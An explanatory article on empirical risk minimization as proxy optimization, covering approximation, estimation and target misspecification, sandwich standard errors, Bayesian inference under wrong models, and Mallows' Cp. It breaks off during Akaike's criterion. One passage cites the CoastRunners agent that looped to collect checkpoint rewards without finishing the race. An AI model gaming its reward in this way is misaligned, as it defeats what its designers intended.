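# Empirical risk minimization as proxy optimization: estimation error and misspecification error

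## Training loss, population risk and the goal

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a general machine learning method that picks, from a set of candidate predictors, the one with the lowest average error on a sample of examples. Fitting a straight line to data points by least squares is an instance of ERM, and so, roughly, is much of neural network training.

People care about the error on the training sample mainly because it stands in for the error on cases the algorithm has not yet met, which in turn stands in for whatever they want the predictor to do. Both substitutions can fail. A small sample may misrepresent the population it came from, the set of candidates may contain no good predictor, and the examples may be labeled wrongly. Statisticians have worked on telling these errors apart since the 1920s, and machine-learning theorists have added their own tools since the 1970s. Both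 groups ask how much of the gap between a low training error and a good result their theory controls.

### Sample, population and hypothesis class

Vapnik models the learning problem with three components in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991). A generator draws inputs x at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor returns an output y, the label, for every input according to another fixed but unknown distribution, so the same input may receive different labels. A learning machine can implement any function from a given set, usually called the hypothesis class, whose members are called predictors. The problem of learning is to choose the predictor that best approximates the supervisor's response.

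To compare predictors, the theory needs a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which puts a number on the discrepancy between the prediction f(x) and the label y. For numerical labels a common choice is the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For classification it is often 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Averaging the loss over the n examples in the sample gives the training loss, or empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

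Averaging it over the whole distribution from which the examples came gives the population risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Computing a predictor's training loss requires only the data, but computing its population risk requires the distribution, which is unknown. ERM therefore picks the predictor in the class with the lowest training loss R̂ and relies on its population risk R also being close to the lowest in the class. Vapnik notes that least squares and maximum likelihood, the standard fitting methods of classical statistics, are both instances of ERM. He then asks whether the population risk of the chosen predictor converges to the minimum over the class as the sample grows, and how fast.

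The sample has to consist of independent draws from the distribution that defines R, which is a strong assumption. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that real datasets are often biased and that their examples often depend on one another. They mention a vision model that learned from natural photographs to associate foliage with insects and may fail on an insect in front of an unusual background. More photographs of the same kind would not necessarily help.

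### Four predictors

Four predictors can be called "best" or "chosen" in some sense, and much of the confusion about proxies in machine learning comes from failing to distinguish them.

- f̂ is the predictor that training returns.
- f_F is the predictor in the hypothesis class F with the lowest population risk.
- f* is the predictor with the lowest population risk of all, inside the class or outside it.
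- g is the predictor that people want.

The distances between f̂, f_F and f* have standard names, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set out in 2007. They take f* as the benchmark and call the gap R(f̂) − R(f*) the excess error, or excess risk. When training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, the gap splits into two parts:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)]

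The bracket R(f_F) − R(f*) is the approximation error. It measures how closely the class can come to f* and does not depend on the sample. The bracket R(f̂) − R(f_F) is the estimation error, the extra population risk from minimizing the loss on a sample instead of on the population. It depends on the number of examples and on the capacity of the class, which is roughly how many different patterns its members can fit. Bottou and Bousquet write that larger families of functions have smaller approximation errors and higher estimation errors. If training stops short of the exact minimum, the optimization error is added as another term.

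Even f* usually has some population risk. If the supervisor gives different labels to identical inputs, no function of the input can match all of them, and under squared loss f* predicts the average label for each input. Some textbooks count this unavoidable risk as part of the approximation error, but Bottou and Bousquet exclude it by measuring error relative to f*.

Vapnik's formulation of learning does not include the predictor g. Its goal is to match the supervisor's response, so if the supervisor is systematically mistaken, a perfect solution reproduces the mistakes. This hardly matters for the application in his paper, reading handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A neural network trained by plain ERM misread 5.1% of the test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. The post office wants to know which digit the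 writer meant, and the labels record very nearly that, so f* and g almost coincide and the interesting gap is between f̂ and f*.

In other cases, f* and g can be far apart. Maier and colleagues cite an agent trained on the racing game *CoastRunners*, which learned to loop endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards without finishing the race. Its designers wanted it to race, but the score they gave it was a proxy for that, and a larger sample of play would not have corrected the score.

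"Misspecification" can refer to two faults. If f_F differs from f*, the hypothesis class is wrong for the labels (class misspecification). If f* differs from g, the labels or the loss are wrong for the goal (target misspecification). People often describe both by saying "the model is misspecified", which is unhelpful because the remedies differ. A richer class can fix class misspecification, but by itself it does nothing about a supervisor who records the wrong thing.

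### Which substitution the theory covers

Learning therefore involves two substitutions, training loss for population risk and population risk for the goal. Learning theorists have studied the first at length and, under their assumptions, can calculate how many examples are enough to bring the estimation error below a given level.

Maier and colleagues, who make a case for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI systems, argue that a bound on excess risk does not bound the shortfall on the intended goal. They first reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that minimizes the population objective over all possible functions, because approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all nonzero in practice. They then note that even with unlimited data, computation and capacity, the minimizer would be perfect only for the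 objective as written. A learning algorithm needs an explicit function, but people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases open. The shortfall on the goal therefore "can a priori be arbitrarily large" even for a near-optimal predictor.

The claim that misspecification is inevitable is persuasive for a system whose task is to satisfy human preferences in general, but much weaker for one that reads digits. The size of the shortfall in a given case depends on the distance between f* and g, which the general argument does not determine, so it helps to have an example where one can calculate everything.

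### A worked example

Suppose the input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The recorded label is x² plus noise that is independent of x, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, but the value people want is x. For example, x could be the share of a job that a worker has finished. Fair credit would be x, but the supervisor who records the credit undervalues partly finished work. At x = 0.5 the average label is 0.25 instead of 0.5, while at x = 0 and x = 1 the labels are correct on average.

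Under squared loss, f* is the average label at each x, which is x². Its population risk is the variance of the noise, 0.3² = 0.09. Any other predictor f has a population risk of 0.09 plus the average of (f(x) − x²)², so its excess risk is its average squared distance from x². The corresponding measure for the goal is the average squared distance from x.

Suppose the hypothesis class consists of straight lines, a + bx. With unlimited data, least squares sets the slope b to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is the mean label minus the slope times the mean input, 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the best line for the labels is x − 1/6. Its approximation error is the average of (x² − x + 1/6)², which is 1/180. The line is 1/6 below the wanted value, x, at every input, so the squared distance between them is 1/36.

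Now enlarge the class to quadratics, a + bx + cx². The class contains x², so the approximation error falls to zero. The squared distance from the wanted value becomes the average of (x² − x)², which is 1/5 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/30. That is higher than 1/36. Here are the same quantities for constants, the smallest class of the three, and for the wanted predictor itself:

| Predictor | Population risk | Excess risk | Squared distance from the wanted value |
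|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant, 1/3 | 0.179 | 4/45 ≈ 0.089 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Best line, x − 1/6 | 0.096 | 1/180 ≈ 0.006 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| Best quadratic, x² | 0.090 | 0 | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 |
| Wanted predictor, x | 0.123 | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 | 0 |

The wanted predictor, x, is a straight line, so a learner restricted to lines could return it. ERM will not return it even with unlimited data, because x − 1/6 has a lower population risk.

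Moving from constants to lines improves both the proxy and the goal, but moving from lines to quadratics improves the proxy and harms the goal. This resembles Goodhart's law, an informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar expected pattern for agents that learn to maximize a reward. Optimizing a proxy at first improves the true objective, until the correlation between the two breaks down and further optimization does harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the worked example, the further optimization comes from a richer function class, not from longer training.

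The reversal has a geometric explanation. Least squares finds the line nearest to x² in average squared distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from x² to any line equals the squared distance from x² to the best line plus the squared distance between the two lines. For the line x, this gives 1/30 = 1/180 + 1/36. Since the wanted predictor is itself a line, restricting the learner to lines removes part of the supervisor's distortion, and the amount removed equals the approximation error, 1/180. Quadratics fit the labels better by that amount and reproduce that much more of the distortion.

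The example uses x and x² to produce this reversal, which is not a general rule. If people had wanted x³ and the labels had stayed the same, moving from lines to quadratics would have reduced the squared distance to the wanted value from about 0.021 to 0.010. A richer class brings the learner closer to f*, but whether it also brings the learner closer to g depends on where g lies.

A finite sample adds estimation error. For least squares, this is about the number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by n, which gives 2 × 0.09/n for lines and 3 × 0.09/n for quadratics. (The true figure for lines is slightly higher, because the curvature that a line cannot fit acts like extra noise.) With 100 examples, the estimation error is about 0.0018 for lines and 0.0027 for quadratics, and the expected squared distance from the wanted value is about 0.030 and 0.036. With 10,000 examples, the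 estimation errors are a hundred times smaller. The distances level off near 0.028 and 0.033, and more data will not reduce them further.

A statistician who sees only the inputs and labels can estimate nearly all of this except the part that concerns the goal. The same data would arise whether people wanted x, x² or x³, so no calculation on the data alone can tell these cases apart. ERM would return the same predictor in each case, with the same guarantee on its excess risk, but the best quadratic misses the three goals by 1/30, 0 and 1/105.

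A bound on excess risk still helps bound the distance from f̂ to the goal g. Under squared loss, the triangle inequality implies that the root-mean-square distance from f̂ to g is at most the distance from f̂ to f* plus the distance from f* to g. The distance from f̂ to f* is the square root of the excess risk, which for a quadratic fitted to 100 examples is typically about 0.05. The distance from f* to g is the square root of 1/30, about 0.18, and finding it requires information about the goal beyond the recorded labels.

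## What an estimate converges to when the model is wrong, 1922 to 1982

In the worked example, a learner restricted to straight lines converges to x − 1/6 as its data grow, even though the average label is x². More generally, when someone fits a formula to data that do not follow it, the estimate still converges, but statisticians took about sixty years to work out what it converges to and how precisely a sample can locate that value.

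### Fisher's three problems

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, took the purpose of statistics to be reducing a mass of data to a few numbers that keep the relevant information. To do this, a statistician treats the observations as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population and describes that population by a mathematical law with a few parameters. Fisher divided the work into three kinds of problem. Specification is choosing the law's mathematical form, such as a normal curve. Estimation is choosing a method for calculating the parameters from the sample. Distribution is working out how the calculated values vary between random samples.

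Fisher wrote that specification was "entirely a matter for the practical statistician". He advised statisticians to use forms that experience suggests and that they know how to handle, with more elaborate forms for larger bodies of data, and then to test the choice. He thought that Karl Pearson's goodness-of-fit test removed the danger of choosing a form by trial. This leaves open what an estimate measures if the form is wrong and the statistician uses it anyway.

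Fisher called a statistic consistent if it equals the parameter when calculated from the whole population. In one of his examples, one can estimate the standard deviation of a normal population with the root-mean-square deviation from the mean, or with the average absolute deviation multiplied by √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. Both are consistent, but Fisher preferred the root-mean-square method because the other needs 14% more observations for the same precision.

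If the population is uniform between 0 and 1 but the statistician still assumes it is normal, the root-mean-square method converges to 0.289, the true standard deviation, and the other method converges to 0.313. When the model is correct, the choice of method affects only precision, but here it changes the value the estimate converges to, and more data will not remove the difference.

### Theil and the missing variable

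Economists ran into the problem early because they wanted to interpret individual coefficients, such as the effect of a price or an input, and rarely had data on everything that mattered. Theil (1957), in *Specification Errors and the Estimation of Economic Relationships*, observed that economic work usually starts from a "maintained hypothesis", a general framework that nobody tests, and that most results hold only if that framework is correct. His theorem gives the bias in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable.

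Suppose the outcome is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the variables are measured from their means, but the analyst regresses y on x₁ alone. Split the missing variable into a part that x₁ predicts and a remainder, x₂ = δx₁ + r, where δ is the slope from regressing x₂ on x₁ and r is uncorrelated with x₁. Substituting gives

y = (β₁ + δβ₂)x₁ + β₂r + noise

so the estimated slope has the expected value β₁ + δβ₂. The bias, δβ₂, is the effect of the missing variable times the slope that links it to the included one.

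For example, suppose that the yield of a farm is exactly 2 × fertilizer + 3 × soil quality, and that farmers with better soil use more fertilizer:

| Farm | Fertilizer | Soil quality | Yield | Yield predicted from fertilizer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7.9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 12 | 11.1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14.3 |

Regressing soil quality on fertilizer gives a slope of 0.4. By Theil's formula, the regression of yield on fertilizer alone has a slope of 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2, which is also what least squares gives on these four farms. This is the best slope for predicting the yield of another farm in the same region when only its fertilizer is known, but the right number for telling a farmer what one more unit of fertilizer will do on her own soil is 2. Four thousand farms with the same pattern would still give 3.2, while measuring soil quality and adding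 it to the regression would give 2.

The bias disappears if the missing variable has no effect (β₂ = 0) or has no linear association with the included one (δ = 0). Dufour (2002) adds in *Specification errors in linear regression models* that the incomplete regression can still have the smaller mean squared error, because leaving out a variable reduces the variance of the other estimates. If the four yields also contain noise with a standard deviation above about 1.34, the biased slope is on average closer to 2 than the unbiased one. With 400 farms of the same pattern, the standard deviation would have to exceed about 13.4.

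### The closest member of the model

Theil's formula applies when someone knows which variable is missing. A more general account needs a measure of how far a model lies from the truth, and the one that turned out to fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the data come from a distribution p and a member of the model assigns them the distribution q, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = E[log p(Y) − log q(Y)]

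where the expectation is over data from p. It is the average amount by which the true distribution beats q in log-probability, per observation. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric in p and q, and a q that gives almost no probability to things that do happen has a very large divergence.

Maximum likelihood, the estimation method that Fisher championed, picks the parameter θ under which the observed data were most probable. This is ERM with the loss −log q_θ(y). For any fixed θ, the average loss over a growing sample converges to its expectation, which splits into two terms:

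E[−log q_θ(Y)] = E[−log p(Y)] + D(p‖q_θ)

Because E[−log p(Y)] does not depend on θ, the parameter that minimizes the expected loss also minimizes the divergence from the true distribution p, whether or not the model contains p. Econometricians call this the pseudo-true parameter, θ*. Under this loss, D(p‖q_θ*) is the approximation error.

The argument so far covers one value of θ at a time, but the estimate minimizes the average loss on the sample over all values. To conclude that it converges to θ*, one needs the average losses to converge uniformly over the whole model and θ* to be unique. Several authors gave conditions of this kind.

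Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the parameter values and uses the likelihood of the data to update it to a posterior distribution. If the model is correct, the posterior under standard conditions concentrates on the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and it may never settle on a distribution over them.

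A coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the model allows only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, with even prior odds, and the real coin is fair. Both values have the same divergence from the truth, ½ log(4/3) ≈ 0.144. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A difference of ten is common after 100 tosses and gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for a wrong value. As the tosses continue, the difference keeps changing sign, and the posterior swings between near-certainty in one wrong value and near-certainty in the other. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

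Peter Huber proved the corresponding result for maximum likelihood in 1967, in a paper on its behaviour under nonstandard conditions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White credits Berk and Huber with first asking whether estimates converge when the model is wrong, and brings the answers into one framework. He asks whether the estimate still converges to a meaningful limit, whether its errors are still approximately normal in large samples, and whether its behaviour can be used to detect that the model is wrong. He finds that the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the right value for the quantity of interest.

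A wrong model can still estimate some quantities correctly. Suppose an analyst fits a normal curve to waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The closest normal curve has the correct mean and standard deviation, both 1. But its median is also 1, while the true median is 0.69, and it gives negative waiting times a probability of 16%. As she records more waits, her estimate of the average converges to the true value, but her estimate of the median converges to a value 0.31 too high. Similarly, when a model infers people's preferences from their choices, a wrong assumption about how people choose can shift the estimated preferences.

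### The sandwich variance

The standard error, the estimated standard deviation of an estimate across samples, is the usual measure of how far an estimate from a finite sample is likely to be from its limit. Statistical software normally calculates it by assuming that the model is correct, and White found that the standard tests are invalid when the model is wrong.

The reason comes out of a short derivation, given here for a single parameter. Let ℓ(θ) = −log q_θ(Y) be the loss on one observation, with primes for derivatives in θ. At the estimate θ̂, the average of ℓ′ over the sample is zero. Expanding this average around θ* gives

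θ̂ − θ* ≈ − (sample average of ℓ′(θ*)) / (sample average of ℓ″(θ*))

Since θ* minimizes the expected loss, ℓ′(θ*) has mean zero, and its variance is J = E[ℓ′(θ*)²]. The numerator therefore has variance J/n, while the denominator converges to H = E[ℓ″(θ*)]. It follows that

Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits in the middle of the formula. The same formula holds for several parameters, with H and J as matrices.

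The textbook variance is H⁻¹/n, which is correct if J = H. That equality holds whenever the data come from q_θ. The probabilities under q_θ sum to 1 for every θ, so the derivatives of the sum are zero. The first derivative gives E[ℓ′] = 0 and the second gives E[ℓ″] = E[ℓ′²], where the expectations are over q_θ. If the data come from a different distribution p, the averages of ℓ″ and ℓ′² can differ. White also used this difference to test whether a model is wrong.

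Counts are a common case. An analyst models the number of accidents per month at a junction as Poisson, a distribution whose variance equals its mean. Suppose the real counts have mean 4 and variance 16 because some months are much worse than others. For the Poisson loss, H = 1/4 and J = 16/4² = 1. With 100 independent months, the textbook standard error is √(4/100) = 0.2 and the sandwich standard error is √(16/100) = 0.4. The estimated mean still converges to 4, but a 95% interval based on the textbook standard error contains 4 only about 67% of the time.

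For least squares with a matrix of inputs X, the sandwich is (X′X)⁻¹(X′DX)(X′X)⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix of the squared residuals. Each squared residual is a poor estimate of the noise variance at its point, but the middle term averages over many of them, and White showed in 1980 that this makes the formula accurate in large samples. Economists use it mostly to correct for noise that is larger at some inputs than at others. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Richard Berk (not the Robert Berk of 1966) and colleagues (2019) stress a less familiar result of White's, that the formula is also correct when the relation is not linear.

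Buja and colleagues compare the usual and sandwich standard errors on data from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, using a linear regression of the number of homeless people on income, ethnicity and building use. For the percentage of commercial property, the usual standard error is 0.273 and the sandwich standard error is 0.397. The larger value lowers the ratio of the estimate to its standard error from 2.70 to 1.86, below the conventional threshold of about 2. For median income, the sandwich standard error is smaller than the usual one, at 0.108 compared with 0.187. Buja and colleagues show that in principle the usual standard error can be too small or too large by any factor, although they expect it to be too small more often in practice.

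The correction hardly matters in the worked example. With 100 examples, the usual standard error for the slope is about 0.107 and the correct one is about 0.109. They are close because the noise in the labels is much larger than the curvature that the line misses. If the supervisor instead records exactly x², without noise, the slope still varies between samples, because lines fitted to different sets of points on a curve differ. The slope's standard deviation is then about 0.032, but the usual formula gives 0.026, about a fifth too small.

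### Where the data fall

A pseudo-true parameter depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose workers may now take on up to two jobs' worth of work, so that x is uniform between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and the supervisor still records x² on average. The covariance of x and x² is now 2/3 and the variance of x is 1/3, so the slope is 2. The mean label is 4/3 and the mean input is 1, so the intercept is 4/3 − 2 = −2/3. The best line has moved from x − 1/6 to 2x − 2/3, although the relation between inputs and labels is the same.

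| Range of x | Best line | Approximation error | Divergence from the truth, per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5x − 1/24 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 0.031 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 2/3 | 0.0889 | 0.494 |

The divergences assume normal noise with the standard deviation of 0.3 from before, so each one is the approximation error divided by 2 × 0.09. They measure how easily the curvature can be detected. With 100 examples from the range 0 to 1, the log-likelihood of the true curve exceeds that of the best line by about 3.1 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 22 to 1. On the range 0 to 0.5 the difference is only 0.2, so almost any analyst would accept the line. Buja and colleagues make the general point that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs.

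Buja and colleagues also prove that if the average label is a linear function of the inputs, every distribution of inputs gives the same best line, as long as the inputs vary enough to determine one. Similarly, the best quadratic in the worked example is x² on all three ranges because the quadratic model is correct. If the average label is not linear in the inputs, some pair of input distributions gives different lines. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same model, with the same underlying relation, and still estimate different slopes because their inputs are distributed differently. Buja and colleagues suggest this as one reason why results in a meta-analysis disagree.

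This dependence can lead to large errors when the inputs change after training. On the range from 0 to 2, the line x − 1/6 has an excess risk of 0.672, while the best line there has 0.089. Standard errors from the original range, including sandwich standard errors, do not reflect this error, because they measure the distance to the best line for the original inputs.

### Freedman's objection

David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in his 2006 paper *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* that a correct standard error may be of little use if the limit of the estimate is an artefact of a wrong model. If the model is nearly correct, he wrote, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps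 as descriptive statistics. He saw no clear reason why applied researchers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

Buja and colleagues quote that line and answer that flawed models are a fact of life. Analysts may fail to detect the flaw, or may tolerate it because a simple summary is useful. In their view, the coefficient of the best approximation is then not intrinsically wrong and only needs a suitable interpretation. They interpret a least-squares slope as a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, in which pairs that lie further apart count more. On the curve x², the slope between the points at x and x′ is x + x′. The weighted average of these slopes is 1 over the range 0 to 1 and 2 over the range 0 to 2, matching the two slopes found above. They concede that there is sometimes no overall direction to summarize. For example,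 if x ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the best line through x² would be flat.

Freedman's two cases leave out an important third, in which the model badly misspecifies the noise but still estimates the quantity of interest correctly. In the accident counts, for example, the Poisson model recovers the mean but misstates its standard error by half. Dufour notes that least squares remains unbiased when only the variances or correlations of the noise are misspecified. In these cases only the standard errors are wrong, and the sandwich estimator corrects them.

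Freedman's argument is stronger when the model is wrong about the relation itself and the analyst wants more than a summary. With 400 farms that follow the same pattern as the four above and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a sandwich interval for the fertilizer slope runs from about 3.1 to 3.3. The interval is valid for the slope among these farms, but it would badly mislead a farmer who took it for the effect of fertilizer, which is 2. In the worked example with 10,000 examples, the interval for the height of the line at x = 0.5 is about 0.327 to 0.339, while the average label there is 0.25 and the value people want is 0.5.

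King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that when the robust and classical standard errors differ, the model is bad enough that it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that nothing else is biased. They therefore treat a difference as a symptom to investigate. This seems the better habit, at least where the analyst has more variables or a richer model to try. What the parameters mean is still unsettled. Shalizi (2009), in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, reviewed White's 1994 book on misspecification and recommended its results to anyone who uses parametric models for scientific inference. In *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), he still listed the interpretation of parameters in wrong models among the things he wanted to understand better.

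### Bayesian inference with wrong models

Berk's results covered the limit of the posterior for fairly simple models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to models that no finite list of parameters can describe. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the members of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, among those the prior allows. How fast it concentrates depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near those members.

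A posterior can concentrate in the right place and still be too narrow. With a flat prior, the posterior for the accident rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2, the same as the textbook standard error, but estimates from repeated samples would vary by 0.4. A Bayesian analyst with a wrong model can therefore be overconfident in the same way as a classical one.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen reported a worse failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They found that Bayesian inference with linear models can be inconsistent when the models are wrong, meaning that the posterior fails to settle on the best available model as data accumulate. This does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart, whose result requires conditions on the model and the prior, but it shows that the failure can occur even with ordinary models.

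Such failures are hard to notice partly because Bayesians forecast with an average over the members of the model, weighted by posterior probability. The average can lie outside the model and closer to the truth than any member. In the coin example, equal weights on 1/4 and 3/4 give a forecast of 1/2, which is right for a fair coin although both members are wrong. Good forecasts from the average are therefore weak evidence that the posterior has concentrated on a good member.

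As a repair, Grünwald and van Ommen proposed raising the likelihood to a power ω, which they call the learning rate (unrelated to the step size in neural network training). Setting ω = 1 gives standard Bayesian inference, and a value below 1 gives the data less weight relative to the prior. When the model is wrong, values other than 1 can give better calibrated or sharper posteriors. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) describes a broader version that replaces the likelihood with any suitable loss.

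In the accident-count example, a learning rate ω can correct the width of the posterior. Raising the likelihood to the power ω has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of observations by ω. Widening the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 requires a quarter of the effective sample, so ω = 1/4, which is H/J. With several parameters, one number is usually not enough. In the worked example, the usual variance is correct for the height of the line at x = 0.5 but about 3% too small for its slope, so no single ω corrects both.

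Statisticians have not agreed on how to choose ω. One approach simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports an exact degeneracy in this method for Gaussian models. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* instead selects ω by scoring how accurately the posterior estimates the causal effect of interest, so the choice depends on that effect as well as on the fit to the data.

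## Why training error is too low, and the corrections of Mallows and Akaike, since 1964

White's analysis covers the value an estimate converges to and how much it varies between samples. Someone who fits a model to make predictions also needs to know how large its errors will be on new cases. The model's average error on the training sample usually underestimates them. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explains that fitting chooses a model that lies near the observed points, so the model looks more accurate on those points than it is.

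His example is the record of an American football player who attempted 100 field goals between 1969 and 1972. A logistic regression that predicted the probability of success from distance misclassified 31 of the kicks. Efron estimated that its error rate on new kicks would be only about 1.2 percentage points higher, because the model had two parameters and 100 data points. When he refitted it to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random, it misclassified 8 of them, and the estimated difference grew to 6.6 points.

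### Optimism

Statisticians call the expected shortfall optimism. For squared loss it has an exact formula. Keep the inputs x₁, …, xₙ fixed and write each label as yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the average label at xᵢ and εᵢ is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂ᵢ be the fitted value at xᵢ. The squared error on the training label is

(yᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² = εᵢ² + (μᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² + 2εᵢ(μᵢ − f̂ᵢ)

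Now suppose someone collects a second label at the same input, with fresh noise. The same expansion holds, and the first two terms have the same averages as before. The third term averages zero for the new label, because the fresh noise is independent of f̂ᵢ. For the training label it averages −2 Cov(f̂ᵢ, yᵢ), since a label with positive noise pulls the fitted value up towards itself. Subtracting one error from the other and averaging over the sample gives

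optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(f̂ᵢ, yᵢ)

In Efron's words, the bias "depends on how much each yᵢ affects its own prediction". A prediction fixed before anyone sees the data has no covariance with the labels, and so no optimism. A rule that memorizes the labels has f̂ᵢ = yᵢ and a covariance of σ² at every point. Its training error is zero, but its average squared error on the second set of labels is 2σ².

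Least squares lies between these extremes. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of the labels, f̂ᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼyⱼ, where the weights depend only on the inputs, so the covariance of f̂ᵢ with yᵢ is σ²Sᵢᵢ. The matrix S projects the labels onto the space of functions that the model can fit. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of that space, which is the number of parameters p, so the optimism is 2pσ²/n. The derivation does not assume that the model contains the true averages μᵢ, so the formula also holds when the model is a straight line and the true averages follow a curve.

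### Mallows' Cp

Colin Mallows of Bell Laboratories presented a correction based on this idea in 1964, and other statisticians were already using it when Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, published his own account. He considered an analyst who must decide which variables to include in a regression. He measured the adequacy of a fitted model by its total squared distance from the true averages, in units of the noise variance:

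J = (1/σ²) Σ (f̂ᵢ − μᵢ)²

Noise in the estimated parameters contributes p to the expected value of J. If the model cannot fit the true averages, the misfit contributes B/σ², where B is the sum of squared differences between the averages μᵢ and the model's best approximation to them. An analyst cannot compute J, because it depends on the unknown μᵢ. But the residual sum of squares, RSS, has the expected value (n − p)σ² + B, which also contains B. Eliminating B gives

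E[J] = p + B/σ² = E[RSS]/σ² − n + 2p

Mallows' statistic replaces the expected RSS with the observed one and σ² with an estimate, usually from the largest model under consideration:

Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

The term 2p is the rescaled optimism. For a model without misfit, Cp is close to p on average, so a value well above p suggests that the model is missing something.

In the worked example, suppose the supervisor labels 30 inputs that are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and suppose the analyst knows that the noise variance is 0.09. The best line misses the average label x² by 1/180 in mean square, so B is about 30/180 and the misfit adds 1.85 to the line's Cp. Averaged over the noise, the results for four classes of predictor are:

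| Class | Parameters | Training error | Error on new labels | Cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 30.6 |
| Lines | 2 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 3.85 |
| Quadratics | 3 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 3 |
| Cubics | 4 | 0.078 | 0.102 | 4 |

Training error falls with every added parameter, but Cp and the error on new labels are both lowest for quadratics. The ranking of the models depends on sample size, because the misfit term grows with n while the penalty for an extra parameter stays the same. With fewer than about 16 examples, the line would predict new labels better than the quadratic, even though the average label follows a quadratic exactly.

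Mallows extended Cp to any fit that is linear in the labels by replacing p with the sum of the weights Sᵢᵢ. One such fit is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For a data set with ten variables, the inventors of ridge regression had recommended a penalty weight between 0.2 and 0.3, while Mallows' version of Cp gave a value nearer 0.02.

He advised against just taking the model with the lowest Cp. Adding a variable that has no effect raises Cp by 1 on average, with a variance of about 2, so differences of about 1 mean little. For the same ten-variable data, he found that a joint test could not rule out 39 of 58 subsets of the variables. In the worked example, the expected difference in Cp between the line and the quadratic is only 0.85. With normal noise, the quadratic has the lower Cp in about 48% of samples.

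### Akaike's criterion

Cp applies to regression with squared loss. *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (Akaike, 1973) gives a correction for any model fitted by maximum likelihood. Akaike proposed judging a fitted model by its expected log-likelihood on new data. This equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted model from the truth, plus a term that is the same for every model.

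The correction follows from the sandwich calculation. Take one parameter and the loss ℓ(θ) = −log q_θ(Y), with H the expected second derivative at the pseudo-true value θ* and J the variance of the first. The estimate θ̂ minimizes the training loss, so on the sample it beats θ* by about ½H(θ̂ − θ*)². On the population θ* is the minimizer, and there it beats θ̂ by about the same amount. The training loss of θ* itself is unbiased, because θ* does not depend on the sample. The training loss of θ̂ is therefore too low by H(θ̂ − θ*)² on average. Since θ̂ has variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, this equals

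optimism ≈ J/(Hn)

If the model is correct, J equals H and the optimism is 1/n, or p/n for p parameters. Multiplying the corrected loss by 2n, which is only a convention, gives Akaike's information criterion:

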